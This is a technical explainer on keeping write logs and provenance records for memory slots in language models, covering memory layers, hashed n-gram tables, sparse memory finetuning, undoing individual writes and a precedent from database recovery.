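# Write logs and provenance records for memory slots in deployed language models

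## What a memory slot is and what a record of its changes would contain

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. In the conventional design these are dense weights, which are all used to process every input, and a single training step changes nearly all of them slightly. Many current models divide part of their weights into "experts" and use only a few at a time, but each expert is still a block of millions of numbers. An engineer who wants to know where such a model stores a library's opening date, or which document the date came from, has no particular place to look.

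Some recent models have a large table of vectors (lists of numbers) in addition to their dense weights. Each vector, called a memory slot, has its own address, and the model reads only a few slots for any given piece of text. An update can change a few hundred slots and leave the rest of the model exactly as it was, which makes it possible to track changes in a way that is hard with dense weights. The operator could keep a write log, an append-only record of every change to a slot. The log would show which slots changed, which data were responsible, when the change happened, and what the slots held before. Databases have long had similar logs. An operator might use the log to trace a wrong answer to a bad document or to undo a single update. How well it would support these uses depends on how models select slots and how training changes them.

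### Slots that a model selects by learned keys

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector, its hidden state, and the model's layers revise that vector one after another. A memory layer does so with the help of a table. In the version that Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, built at Meta, every slot has two learned vectors, a key and a value. The layer turns the hidden state into a query and scores each slot by the inner product of its key with the query, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It keeps the k best-scoring slots and ignores the others. The softmax function converts the k scores into positive weights s₁ to sₖ that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

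y = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₖvₖ

With k = 2 and scores of 2 and 1, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. A gate that also depends on the input then scales y before y enters the rest of the computation.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with 1.3 billion parameters and one memory layer of a million slots, each holding 1,024 numbers. For each token, the model does four lookups that select 32 slots each, so it reads at most 128 of the million slots.

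Large memory layers use product keys because scoring a million keys for every token would be slow. Product keys date back to *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). The layer stores two short lists of half-keys, and each pairing of a half-key from one list with one from the other represents a slot, so two lists of 1,024 half-keys cover 1,048,576 slots. The layer splits the query in two, finds the k best half-keys in each list, and compares only the k × k pairings of those half-keys, which always include the k best slots. A slot's address is a pair of numbers (i, j). *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) converts this address to a physical row with the formula n × i + j, where n is the length of each list.

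Berges and colleagues let three layers share one pool of slots, which they scaled to 64 million, so a change that training makes through one layer also alters what the other two read. A log therefore has to identify a slot by its place in the pool, not by layer. The query that selects slots depends on all the layers below the memory layer. If a developer later retrains the dense weights, the same sentence may select different slots, and earlier records of which slots it read may no longer apply.

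### Slots that the recent tokens address directly

An n-gram table has no keys. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the table's rows are the slots. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B*, explains the lookup with the phrase "New York City". When the model reaches "City", the last two tokens are "York City" and the last three are "New York City". Eight hash functions turn each n-gram into eight row numbers. The model fetches these sixteen rows, each containing 128 numbers, and joins them into one vector of 2,048 numbers.

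A hash function is fixed arithmetic that maps any input to a row number. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for pairs of tokens. It multiplies the previous token's number by the vocabulary size, adds the latest token's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by the number of rows. Suppose the vocabulary has 100 tokens and the table has 97 rows. If "York" is token 12 and "City" is token 34, the sum is 12 × 100 + 34 = 1,234, and dividing by 97 leaves 70, so the pair maps to row 70. Token 20 followed by token 10 gives 2,010, which also leaves 70, so both pairs share a row.

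Such collisions are unavoidable because there are far more possible n-grams than rows. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *FactorEngram* that n-grams sharing a row are typically unrelated in meaning. Using eight hash functions limits the damage, since two phrases that collide under one will seldom collide under all of them. But a write intended for one phrase can still affect others that share one or two of its rows.

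The best-known design of this type is Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) developed at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek and describe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Engram first normalises the tokens, so that capital letters, for instance, make no difference, and then looks up runs of two and three tokens. Since the fetched vector is the same whatever the wider context, Engram adds a gate, which compares the vector with the current hidden state, computes a number α between 0 and 1, and multiplies the vector's contribution by α. A vector that does not fit the context therefore has little effect.

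For record-keeping, the important difference between an n-gram table and a memory layer is how the read set, the slots that a given input reads, is determined. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) writes this set as A(x), the row addresses that an input x requests, which are a tiny part of the table's N rows. With an n-gram table, A(x) depends only on the tokens, so, as *User as Engram* (2026) notes, an operator knows exactly which rows a query will read before the model runs. With learned keys, someone has to run the model up to the memory layer to find out.

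### Which released models have such tables

At least four released models contain large n-gram tables. Liu and colleagues describe LongCat-Flash-Lite, from the Chinese company Meituan. The Qwen team describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), and DeepSeek describes its own model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The fourth is Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Kellogg uses as an example.

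| Model | Parameters in n-gram tables | Other parameters | Tables' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 31.4 billion | 37.1 billion | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 billion | 125 billion | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 196 billion | 552 billion | 26% |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 20.5 billion | 35 billion | 37% |

DeepSeek's model has two Engram modules. Each hashes runs of two, three and four tokens, with eight hash functions per length and about 16 million rows per hash function. The two modules have about 770 million slots in total, and the model reads 48 of them for each token.

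As of early December 2026, no developer is publicly known to write to such a table after release or to publish records for individual slots. Engineers who build serving systems assume that the table won't change. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*, describe Engram memory as static and immutable while a model is answering users. Their system can therefore let several servers share one copy of the table without a mechanism to keep their views of it consistent. An operator who began writing to a live table would have to add one.

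The closest equivalent in a released model is probably MemT-1.0-Pro, from MemTensor and Nvidia. *记忆张量联合英伟达推出 MemT‑1.0‑Pro 记忆原生大模型，已在 Hugging Face 开源* (杨, 2026) reports that the model updates an internal memory after every round of a conversation, and that users can save the memory to a file and load it again later. The memory is a set of fixed-size matrices with gates for writing, erasing and forgetting, and it has no separately addressed slots. A saved file contains the whole state at one moment, but no record of which exchange changed what.

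### The fields of a write log

A write is any change to a slot's stored value, whether it comes from a training step, from solving an equation, or from the model's processing of an input. The table below lists what a log would need to record for each write. The example entry is invented, but its technical settings are the ones Lin and colleagues used to teach a model single facts by sparse memory finetuning, which trains only the slots most specific to the new data.

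| Field | Example entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time and step | 1 December 2026, 09:14 UTC; step 731 | Fixes the order of writes |
| Data | Batch 731: 64 paraphrases of "The Harrow Street library opened in 1911"; source document 20418; checksum of the batch | Links the write to its source |
| Model version | Checkpoint 730, with checksum | Identifies the starting point |
| Slot addresses | 500 of 1,048,576 slots, among them (417, 902), which is row 427,910 | Makes the log searchable by slot |
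| Old values | 500 vectors of 1,024 numbers | Allows a return to the earlier state |
| Change | New values minus old values | Allows removal of this write alone |
| Method | Plain gradient descent, learning rate 2; top 500 slots by specificity to the batch | Allows repetition of the write |
| Optimizer state | None | Same |
| Approver | M. Okafor, content review, 30 November 2026 | Shows who accepted the data |

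The old values come to 512,000 numbers, or about a megabyte at two bytes each. A slot's provenance record is all of its entries in order, which link its present value to the data, procedures and approvals that produced it.

For an n-gram table, the log should give the token sequence that the write was meant for as well as the address, because collisions can map several phrases to the same row. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by leaving the pretrained tables unchanged and storing each edited n-gram's change as a separate update vector. The vector is indexed by the exact tokens, and the system adds it whenever that n-gram appears.

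A complete log would let an operator work out a slot's old value from the change, or the change from the old value. The log should record the change as the difference between what the table held before and after the write, because rounding can make this differ from the step the training algorithm computed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, holds its tables in an eight-bit format, which can represent only a coarse set of numbers. A small computed step may therefore come out larger, smaller or zero once the table has stored the result.

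The fields for method and optimizer state determine whether the data field is correct. Plain gradient descent computes each change from the current batch only. Most training algorithms also keep running averages of earlier updates, called the optimizer state. At each step, DeepSeek's method for its Engram tables keeps 95 percent of the old average and adds 5 percent of the new gradient (the direction in which the current batch pushes the values). Ten steps after a batch, its gradient still has about 60 percent of its original weight in the average. A row can therefore change at a step in which no text read it, because of text from earlier steps. The same method then rescales the whole table of updates by row and by column, so the size of one row's change depends on what happened to the others. A log of such training that listed only the current batch beside each change would, strictly speaking,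 be wrong. Lin and colleagues settled on plain gradient descent because their model forgot less of its earlier knowledge that way, but the method also suits a log much better.

### Three questions about a slot

An operator might want to know which data changed a slot, which data caused an answer, or what the model would be like if it had never seen certain data. These questions are easy to confuse, but the operator can look up the answer only to the first.

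Searching the log for the slot's address is enough to answer that question. A search for row 427,910 returns entry 731 and any other write to that row. The search can identify only the batch behind a write, not the individual examples responsible, because a gradient step combines the effects of everything in the batch. This doesn't matter in the example, since all 64 sentences state the same fact. If the batch contained 64 unrelated documents, the log would list all of them without showing which one mattered.

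Suppose a user asks when the library opened and the model replies "1911". To find the data that caused this answer, the operator needs the write log and also the read set of that exchange, meaning the slots the model read, which the log does not contain. For an n-gram table, anyone can recompute the read set from the text, but for a memory layer the operator must have recorded it or must rerun the same version of the model. Matching the read set against the log gives a list of candidate writes. Some of these may have had little effect on the answer, because a model may read a slot and make almost no use of it.

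*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, gives an example of this. Both models had hashed n-gram tables, and both learned during training to keep the gate values near zero. At one injection point in the larger model, Logos, the average gate value was about 0.0004 on the first pass. When the developers removed the memory from the released version, its average prediction error fell by a negligible 0.0006 nats, and its top choice for the next token stayed the same 97.65 percent of the time. They shipped the models without the tables. Before the removal, every token still read its rows, so a log of reads would have listed thousands of slots that contributed almost nothing.

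Other tables contribute a great deal to a model's performance. Cheng and colleagues switched off the Engram output in a finished model and found that it kept only 29 to 44 percent of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, against 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. They caution that the model had never trained without the table, so some of the loss may come from the disruption itself. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of individual rows. To test one write, an operator could temporarily restore the old values and ask the question again. If "1911" disappears from the answer, the write affected that answer in the current model. The log makes this causal test easy, but the operator has to run the model as well as read the log. Without a log, researchers can only estimate the influence of training examples.

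The standard for removal is the counterfactual model, the one that would exist if the removed data had never been used. This is the hardest thing to establish because the log records only the actual history, in which every later write started from a model that already contained the earlier one. Without the library batch, later batches would have started from different values, produced different gradients and made different changes, possibly in slots that the library batch never touched.

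### Restoring, subtracting and replaying

A slot that holds a single number can show how three ways of undoing a write differ. The slot starts at 0. Write A moves it halfway towards 10, so it now holds 5. Write B moves it halfway towards 20, which adds 7.5 and brings it to 12.5. The operator then has to remove A.

Restoring means putting back the value the slot had before A. The slot returns to 0, which removes B's contribution as well as A's. Subtracting means taking A's recorded change of 5 away from the present value of 12.5, which leaves 7.5. This keeps B's contribution, but that contribution was computed from the value A had left in the slot. Replaying means going back to the state before A and recomputing the later updates without it. B then moves the slot halfway from 0 to 20, giving 10, the value in the counterfactual model.

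Restoring the slot's earlier value and subtracting the change A made both undo A correctly if no write followed it. Subtracting also works if the later changes would have been the same whatever the slot contained, as when B adds a fixed amount. In ordinary training, neither condition usually holds for long, and the error depends on how much A affected the later updates.

The three also require different information in the log. Restoring requires the old values and subtracting requires the changes, so a few megabytes per write are enough for either. Replaying requires the later data in their original order, together with the method, the optimizer state and any random choices made. An operator who logs only batch identifiers and then deletes the batches can no longer replay, even if the log is otherwise complete.

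### What came before the log

If a log starts when a model goes into service, training has already filled the table. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens in batches of about 100 million, or roughly 447,000 steps. At 48 rows per token, a single step can involve nearly five billion reads. The operator can make a checksum or a copy of the released table the log's first entry, but that entry has no field for the data that produced the values. If nobody has written to a slot since release, a search of the log for that slot returns nothing, even though training on many texts may have shaped its value.

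This also limits what undoing a change can achieve. Restoring the 500 slots in the library example returns them to their pretrained values. If a page in the pretraining data also mentioned the year 1911, the model may still give the same answer, either from those slots or from its dense weights.

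## Sparse memory finetuning: logging a few hundred slots per training step

Training a finished model further on new data tends to damage what it already knew, because each step changes weights that other inputs also use. Lin and colleagues at Meta designed sparse memory finetuning to reduce this damage, called catastrophic forgetting, so that models could keep learning after release. They freeze everything except the values in the model's memory layer, and they let each batch change only a few hundred of the million slots. Although they didn't design the method for keeping records, the training program has to list the slots it will change at every step, and a write log needs the same list.

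### How the program chooses the slots

In the experiments on single facts, a batch contains 64 sequences of up to 64 tokens. At 128 reads per token, a batch involves at most 524,288 reads, spread over between a thousand and a hundred thousand different slots. Training all of these slots still caused forgetting. Some of them probably help with grammar or other general tasks, so changing them affects text unrelated to the new fact.

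Lin and colleagues therefore look for slots that the batch reads far more than ordinary text does. They score each slot with TF-IDF, a formula from document retrieval that picks out the words most characteristic of a document:

score(i) = (c(i) / C) × log((|B| + 1) / (b(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is the number of times the batch read slot i, and C is the batch's total number of reads. B is a fixed background set of 1,000 batches of general text, and b(i) is the number of those batches that read slot i at least once. The first factor is large for slots that the batch reads often, and the second is zero for slots that every background batch reads.

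Suppose the batch reads slot A 2,000 times and slot B 400 times, while 990 of the background batches read A and 9 read B. Slot A scores 0.0038 × log(1001/991), or about 0.00004. Slot B scores 0.00076 × log(1001/10), or about 0.0035. B ranks far above A, although the batch reads it a fifth as often.

The program then trains the t slots with the highest scores. The other slots that the batch read still contribute to the model's output but receive no gradient. Lin and colleagues use t = 500 for single facts and t = 10,000 for passages from documents, which contain more information. When they ranked slots by raw read counts instead, the model learned the facts equally well with 500 or more slots but forgot more. With only 50 slots, ranking by raw counts did clearly worse on both learning and forgetting.

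### How much the model forgets

To test the method, Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. With sparse memory finetuning, the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 11 percent. Full finetuning, which trains every weight, lowered the score by 89 percent. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, lowered it by 71 percent. The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods.

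The sparse method used plain gradient descent, while the two comparison methods used AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of gradients. This difference doesn't explain the gap between the methods. With plain gradient descent, the best run of full finetuning scored 0.65 on the new facts, compared with above 0.7 for the sparse method. That run scored only 0.01 on NaturalQuestions, where runs that learned almost nothing scored 0.14. The sparse method also forgot less than the other two when all three used AdamW.

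Low forgetting is good for a write log because it suggests that writing to 500 slots has few side effects elsewhere. The remaining 11 percent suggests that some of the chosen slots also stored other knowledge. Updating 500 slots per step for a thousand steps makes half a million changes to a table of about a million slots.

### Choosing slots by KL divergence

Two papers from a group at the University of Michigan tried a different scoring rule. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added memory layers to an existing small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and scored slots by KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution differs from another. If p(i) is slot i's share of the batch's reads and q(i) is its share of the background's, then:

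score(i) = p(i) × log(p(i) / q(i))

When the model learned trivia facts, TF-IDF better preserved its score on NaturalQuestions. When it learned from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the KL rule was steadier.

In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) refined the rule. The first version counted only how many background batches read each slot, so they changed it to count the total number of reads. They trained the same small model on medical exam questions and measured forgetting on trivia questions. The memory layers sat alongside the model's original weights.

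| Method | Change in exam accuracy (points) | Change in trivia accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory, KL rule | +2.5 | −0.4 |
| Sparse memory, TF-IDF rule | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| LoRA | +4.6 | −6.3 |
| Full finetuning | +5.4 | −9.3 |

Sparse finetuning again caused much less forgetting, but the model also learned less, a drawback Lin and colleagues did not see in their experiments. Gupta and colleagues call their study a work in progress, and it covers one small model and one subject.

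They suggest that the KL rule favours the slots a batch reads most heavily, so the same slots change repeatedly, while TF-IDF spreads the changes more widely. If so, the choice of rule also affects how useful a log is, because an operator may lose more later writes by restoring a slot that has changed often.

### What the log costs

Both groups' programs already produce most of the data needed for a log. Goyal and colleagues' program attaches a counter to the table to record how often each batch reads each slot, then turns the counts into a mask that marks the slots to train. To make a log, an operator could add code that copies the marked rows before each training step, subtracts them from the same rows afterwards, and appends the difference and the batch's identifier to a file.

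Recording the changes from one of Lin and colleagues' fact steps takes about 1 MB, the same as the old values in the example entry. Full finetuning changes all 1.3 billion weights at each step, so recording one step would take 2.6 GB at the same two bytes per number. This saving is per step, and the log keeps growing while the table stays the same size.

| Setting | Slots changed per step | Changes per step | Size of table | Steps until the log is larger |
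|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, facts | 500 | 1 MB | 2.1 GB | about 2,100 |
| Lin and colleagues, documents | 10,000 | 20 MB | 2.1 GB | about 105 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 1,536 in three layers | 2.8 MB | 88 MB | 32 |

Lin and colleagues' document experiment used 1,824 passages. Training on each passage once, with one passage per step, would produce 37 GB of changes, about 17 times the size of the table. Gupta and colleagues trained for three passes over 60,000 questions in batches of 16. This comes to 11,250 steps and about 31 GB of changes to an 88 MB table. The average slot in their model changed up to 350 times.

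The log is smaller relative to the table when the table is larger. Berges and colleagues scaled memory layers to 128 billion parameters, which would occupy 256 GB. If each training step still changed 500 slots of 1,024 numbers, the log would reach that size after about 250,000 steps.

An operator can also log only slot addresses and batch identifiers. The addresses of 500 slots take about 2 KB, so this log is about 500 times smaller than one that includes the changes. The operator can still use it to find which batches changed a slot, but not to restore anything. As a compromise, the operator could keep full changes for recent steps and, for older ones, only the addresses and an occasional copy of the whole table. The operator could then return to a saved state but could no longer subtract an individual old write.

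### What an entry leaves unclear

Each of Lin and colleagues' document batches covers one passage, but the text consists of many variations of that passage generated by a model. An error in one variation could put information in the slots that isn't in the source. A log of only the source passage would then point to the wrong text, so the log should include the generated text as well. Gupta and colleagues' batches each mix 16 exam questions.

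With plain gradient descent, an operator can separate the effects of the examples in a batch. The memory layer's output for token t is a weighted sum of slot values, so the gradient for slot i is the weight sᵢ(t) times g(t), the gradient of the training error with respect to that output, added up over all tokens:

change in vᵢ = −η × Σₜ sᵢ(t) g(t)

Here η is the learning rate. Each token belongs to one example, so the sum splits exactly into one part per example. Storing the parts separately would multiply the size of the log by up to the number of examples in the batch. Even then, a part would not exactly equal its example's effect, because the program chose the 500 slots from the reads of the whole batch and might have chosen others without that example.

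The opposite difficulty is that one fact is spread over many slots. Lin and colleagues defined a fact's core set as the slots that the model reads for every paraphrase of the fact and for the matching test question. This set typically contained 100 to 500 slots. They also found the smallest number of trained slots the model needed to answer the question.

| Fact | Slots in core set | Trained slots needed |
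|---|---|---|
| The length of the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban | 477 | 25 |
| The name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* | 169 | 25 |
| The first US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

An entry with 500 addresses may therefore list several hundred slots that the answer doesn't need, without marking the important ones. Restoring only 25 slots might not remove the fact. Twenty-five were enough when training could change only those, but when training changes 500, it can spread the same information across all of them. For removal, the operator should treat all 500 as one write.

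Optimizers with running averages make even the list of addresses unreliable, because a batch can keep changing slots after its own training step. With AdamW's usual settings, only about a tenth of a batch's effect occurs in its own step. AdamW also commonly applies weight decay, which shrinks every value slightly at each step, including values in slots that no batch has read.

Gupta and colleagues train with AdamW and use a mask to set the gradients of all unselected rows to zero. They describe these rows as frozen for that step, but an optimizer can still change a row whose gradient is zero. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *SparseAdam*, PyTorch's optimizers skip a parameter that has no gradient but still take a step when the gradient is zero. Unless the code prevents it, a row selected in one batch will keep changing after the next batch has masked it. A log based on the mask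 would miss these changes.

SparseAdam avoids this by updating only the entries in a sparse gradient, along with their averages, so the list of addresses is correct. But when a later batch selects the same slot again, the update still depends partly on averages from earlier batches. Plain gradient descent without weight decay has neither problem.

An entry also can't show whether the model can still use what it learned, because later writes may interfere. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, studied this in a model with dense weights, teaching it 20 invented facts one at a time. When they trained each fact by repeating a single statement, the finished model correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46 percent when they used 24 varied examples per fact. In a second experiment, they changed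 the training of the first fact independently of the training of the ten that followed. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the first by 38 percentage points, while using them for the first fact itself made no clear difference.

O'Neill and colleagues also found that a model could retain traces of a fact after it stopped answering questions about it. When the model failed every question about a fact, it typically retained 69 percent of the increase in probability that training had given to the original statement. Memory layers may behave differently, but an operator who removes a write shouldn't take a few failed questions as proof that the information is gone. Comparing the slots with the values they should have is a stronger test, if the operator can work out those values.

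### Why exact undoing requires read sets

Suppose an operator wants to remove batch 731, the example batch that taught the model when the Harrow Street library opened. The next batch, 732, was about something else. Lin and colleagues freeze everything except the slot values, so batch 732's changes depend only on its text and the values of the slots it read. If it read none of the 500 slots that batch 731 had changed, it would have made exactly the same changes without batch 731, and its log entry is still correct. If it read even one of them, the model's output might have been different without batch 731, and so might the changes to all 500 slots that batch 732 trained.

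A write log alone isn't enough to tell whether one update depended on another. For example, batch 732 may have read a slot that batch 731 changed and then trained 500 other slots. The two log entries would share no addresses, even though the second update depended on the first.

The effect can also pass from step to step. To trace it, the operator starts with a set of suspect slots, the 500 that batch 731 changed, and goes through the later steps in order. If a step read a suspect slot, the operator marks that step as affected and adds the slots it changed to the set. To build the counterfactual model, the operator restores the state before batch 731 and goes through the later steps again, applying the recorded changes for unmarked steps and recomputing the marked ones. If every later step is marked, this takes as much work as replaying all of them.

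Recording the read sets would add little to the log. Ten thousand addresses take about 40 KB, against 1 MB for the changes. In Lin and colleagues' design, an operator can also recompute the read sets later from the saved text. The model has only one memory layer, and the layers below it never change, so it always reads the same slots for a given text. The TF-IDF scores depend only on these reads and the fixed background counts, so training on each batch would update the same slots whether or not batch 731 had come before it. The operator can therefore find all the affected steps without rerunning the training.

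Small changes to the design remove this convenience. Gupta and colleagues' model has memory layers at three depths, so changing a value in the lowest layer can change which slots the same text reads in the other two. Unmarked steps are still correct, but a recomputed step may read and train different slots from those in the log, so the operator has to update the marks while recomputing. In one variant, Gupta and colleagues also trained one number per layer that scales the memory's contribution for every input. Each step uses and changes these three numbers, so every later step depends on every earlier one, whichever slots they use.

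### A precedent in database recovery

Database researchers worked on the same problem in the 1990s. *Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks* (Jajodia, Ammann and Liu, 2001), a report for the US Air Force, considers an intruder who makes changes the database accepts as valid, such as altered prices. Honest users then read the false values and base further changes on them. Restoring the database to its state before the attack would remove the damage but also all the good work done since, while undoing only the intruder's changes would leave the later changes that depended on them.

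They proposed tracing which transactions had read damaged values, directly or through other transactions, and repairing only those. The systems of the time didn't keep enough information about reads to do this. *Recovery from Malicious Transactions*, their journal article on the work, describes several ways to obtain it. A database could record reads in its main log or in a separate one. It could also derive them from a profile of each type of transaction, prepared in advance, much as an operator could recompute a batch's read set from its text.

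Jajodia and colleagues also developed methods for repairing a database while it stays in use. During such a repair, new transactions can read damaged values that haven't been fixed yet and spread the damage. A model that continues to train during a repair would have the same problem, so the operator would have to pause training or hold back batches that read suspect slots.

The comparison is limited because a database transaction can end the dependence by replacing a damaged value with an unrelated correct one, while a gradient step adds to whatever the slot already contains, so a suspect slot stays suspect. Dependence can also spread much faster in training, since a batch may read thousands of slots, far more than the number of records a typical transaction reads.

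### How many later steps would be affected

Suppose a later batch reads 10,000 different slots, chosen uniformly at random from 1,048,576. Each of the 500 changed slots then has a 0.95 percent chance of being read. The batch reads about five of them on average, and the chance that it misses all 500 is about 0.9905⁵⁰⁰, or 0.8 percent. Under these assumptions, nearly every later step is affected, so tracing the dependence saves almost nothing.

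Actual reads are far from uniform. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* measures the imbalance by the KL divergence between the distribution of reads and a uniform one, which is zero when the model uses all slots equally. *Differentiable Random Access Memory using Lattices* (2021) reports a value of 1.57 for a product-key memory with 65,536 slots, 99.99 percent of which the model used at least once. That is as uneven as spreading all reads equally over about a fifth of the slots. The imbalance can be much worse in memories that collapse onto a small fraction of their slots, which *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes and adds a training objective to prevent.

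Reads are uneven, and TF-IDF favours slots that the model rarely reads on background text, so these slots are less likely to be read in an unrelated batch than the uniform calculation assumes. If each of the 500 slots had a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in an unrelated batch, and these chances were independent, the probability of reading at least one would fall from 99 to 39 percent. Slots for the same subject probably tend to appear together, which would lower the probability further by concentrating the overlaps in fewer batches.

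The overlap is probably higher for batches on related subjects. Lin and colleagues' 1,824 passages come from the Wikipedia pages behind 100 questions, so many describe the same people or events. Even a probability of 39 percent only delays the spread, because each affected step can add another 500 suspect slots. If these are just as likely to appear in later batches, about 98 percent of steps after the first ten or so are affected. Tracing would save the most work when the unwanted batch is recent or few later batches share its subject. An operator could measure the actual overlap from the read counts the training program already collects.

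A different design, from *Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026), makes overlaps easier to predict. It stores facts about a user in a LoRA adapter with 32 columns of trainable numbers and assigns each fact to two of them, which allows 496 combinations. The model uses the same two columns to write the fact and to recall it. Since a write reads only the columns it may change, the list of changed columns also serves as the read set. Two randomly chosen pairs share a column only 12 percent of the time, but with 32 columns, a few dozen facts are enough to make sharing common. A new fact also replaces the rate at which the older contents of its columns fade.

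In the complete system, a small controller network decides whether to store each new fact, how many training steps to spend on it and how quickly it should fade. The controller bases these decisions partly on a running summary of everything the user has reported so far. Removing one fact from the history might therefore change how the controller treats a later fact, even if the two have no column in common.

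## Hashed n-gram tables: records of users' facts and of batch edits

A text's tokens alone determine which rows of an n-gram table the model looks up, so anyone with the text and the hashing rule can list every row that training on it could have changed. An auditor can use this list to check a log entry against its stated source without access to the model. Two systems write facts to such tables after pretraining. *User as Engram* stores personal facts separately for each user, and *EngramEdit* corrects facts for all users in batches.

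### Checking an entry against its source

To recompute the addresses, an auditor needs the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the constants of every hash function. If the design normalises tokens first, the auditor also needs the list of equivalent tokens. *Memory Grafting* (2026) gives the address that hash function k produces at position t as:

z = φₙ,ₖ(P(xₜ₋ₙ₊₁), …, P(xₜ))

Here xₜ is the token at position t, n is the length of the run, P replaces each token with its normalised form, and φₙ,ₖ is the hash function.

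Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) relied on this property in *Writability and the Pathway*, where they attached two new n-gram tables to GPT-2, a small, older language model. They taught it 50 invented facts, such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380", by training only the rows that the sentences address. This was 7,819 rows in one table and 7,821 in the other, out of 9.6 million in each. The addresses depend on the exact constants of all 24 hash functions, so they print those constants, and a write log should store them too.

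The program used Adam, whose running averages can move a row after its own training step. But the same set of rows stayed trainable throughout, so the averages for the other rows stayed at zero and those rows never moved. Without this precaution, an auditor might find changes in rows that the source text could not have addressed. The log entry would then look wrong even if the operator had recorded the source honestly.

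A row outside the computed set therefore means that the stated source is incomplete or that something else changed the row. But a row inside the set doesn't confirm the source. As *TF-Engram* (2026) notes, hashing maps many token sequences into one fixed-size table, so many other texts would pass the same test.

Even without collisions, an address identifies a few words and not the subject they describe. Gao and colleagues tested this with prompts about 50 other invented subjects they had written nothing about. Each prompt ended in a phrase from the training sentences, such as "was founded in the year", and at the last token the model read only rows that training had changed. In 69 percent of cases, the reply contained an answer the model had learned for a different subject. When they rephrased the prompts as questions, the model read no changed rows at the last token, and the rate fell to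 4 percent.

### How a personal fact becomes sixteen rows

In *User as Engram*, Bojie Li of Pine AI splits each fact into a trigger and an answer. For "My doctor's name is Dr. Patel", the answer is "Patel" and the trigger is everything before it. Eight hash functions use the trigger's last two tokens and eight use its last three, so the trigger addresses about 16 rows. The system changes these rows so that the model continues the trigger with "Patel". No one had released weights from a model trained with Engram, so Li trained four small models with 178 million to 1.22 billion parameters.

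Li compares three ways of computing the new values. The last column gives the share of facts for which the model's top choice was correct when a user had 100 facts.

| Method | How it works | Time per fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed form | Solves one equation for the value that pushes the output towards the answer | under 1 ms | 6% |
| Separate optimisation | Takes 15 gradient steps for each fact | about 1 s | 38% |
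| Joint optimisation | Takes 2,000 steps on all the user's rows, using one randomly chosen fact per step | 0.44 s | 68% |

The closed-form values push the output in the right direction, but the model's gate suppresses them. This method got only 1 of 16 facts right even when Li wrote them one at a time to the smallest model. Values optimised separately for each fact work better alone but interfere when the model reads rows from several facts at once. Joint optimisation starts from the closed-form values, averages them where facts share a row, and then adjusts all the rows until they work together.

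Joint optimisation is the most accurate method and the hardest to audit. An auditor with a copy of the model can recompute a closed-form value, because it depends only on the answer and on fixed weights. To check separate optimisation, the auditor has to repeat 15 gradient steps. To check joint optimisation, the auditor needs the user's complete list of facts and the random order in which the program drew them. Joint optimisation also uses Adam, so a step on one fact can change the rows of another. A row's final value therefore depends on the whole list, even if only one fact's trigger addresses it.

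An address check can't confirm the answer, because the answer doesn't affect the address. A source that names Dr. Patel and one that names Dr. Vasquez lead to the same rows if their triggers match. The fact also carries over to other sentences with the same ending. In one test, Li wrote a fact for "My doctor's name is Dr." and found that the model also completed "My GP is Dr." correctly. The model would also read some or all of the same rows for a sentence about the user's dentist that ended in "is Dr."

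When the wording differs more, the model reads other rows and does not retrieve the fact. Li's remedy is to write the fact once for each expected phrasing. Five phrasings with different endings involve about 80 rows, so the log would need to link all of those rows to one fact.

### The override map as a partial log

This process produces an override map, a list of row numbers with the user's own values for those rows. The map takes about 88 KB for 100 facts. When a request arrives, the server saves the original rows, writes the user's values into the table, runs the model and puts the originals back.

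The map records what the system changed and for whom, and the base table contains the old values. The map doesn't record when the user stated a fact, which conversation it came from, which fact accounts for which row, or what an earlier version of the map contained. An operator could add all of this with little extra storage, since the sentences behind 100 facts take up only a few kilobytes.

The record should also include the model version, because the values work only with the weights used to compute them. In *Engram cartridges*, a hobbyist known as lewisdog publishes small removable fact tables with a manifest that lists the key formats, the number of facts and a fingerprint of the base model. One table covers a season of English football results. The developer trained it with a particular LoRA adapter already merged into the model, so the base model's fingerprint alone would not identify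 the right combination of model and adapter.

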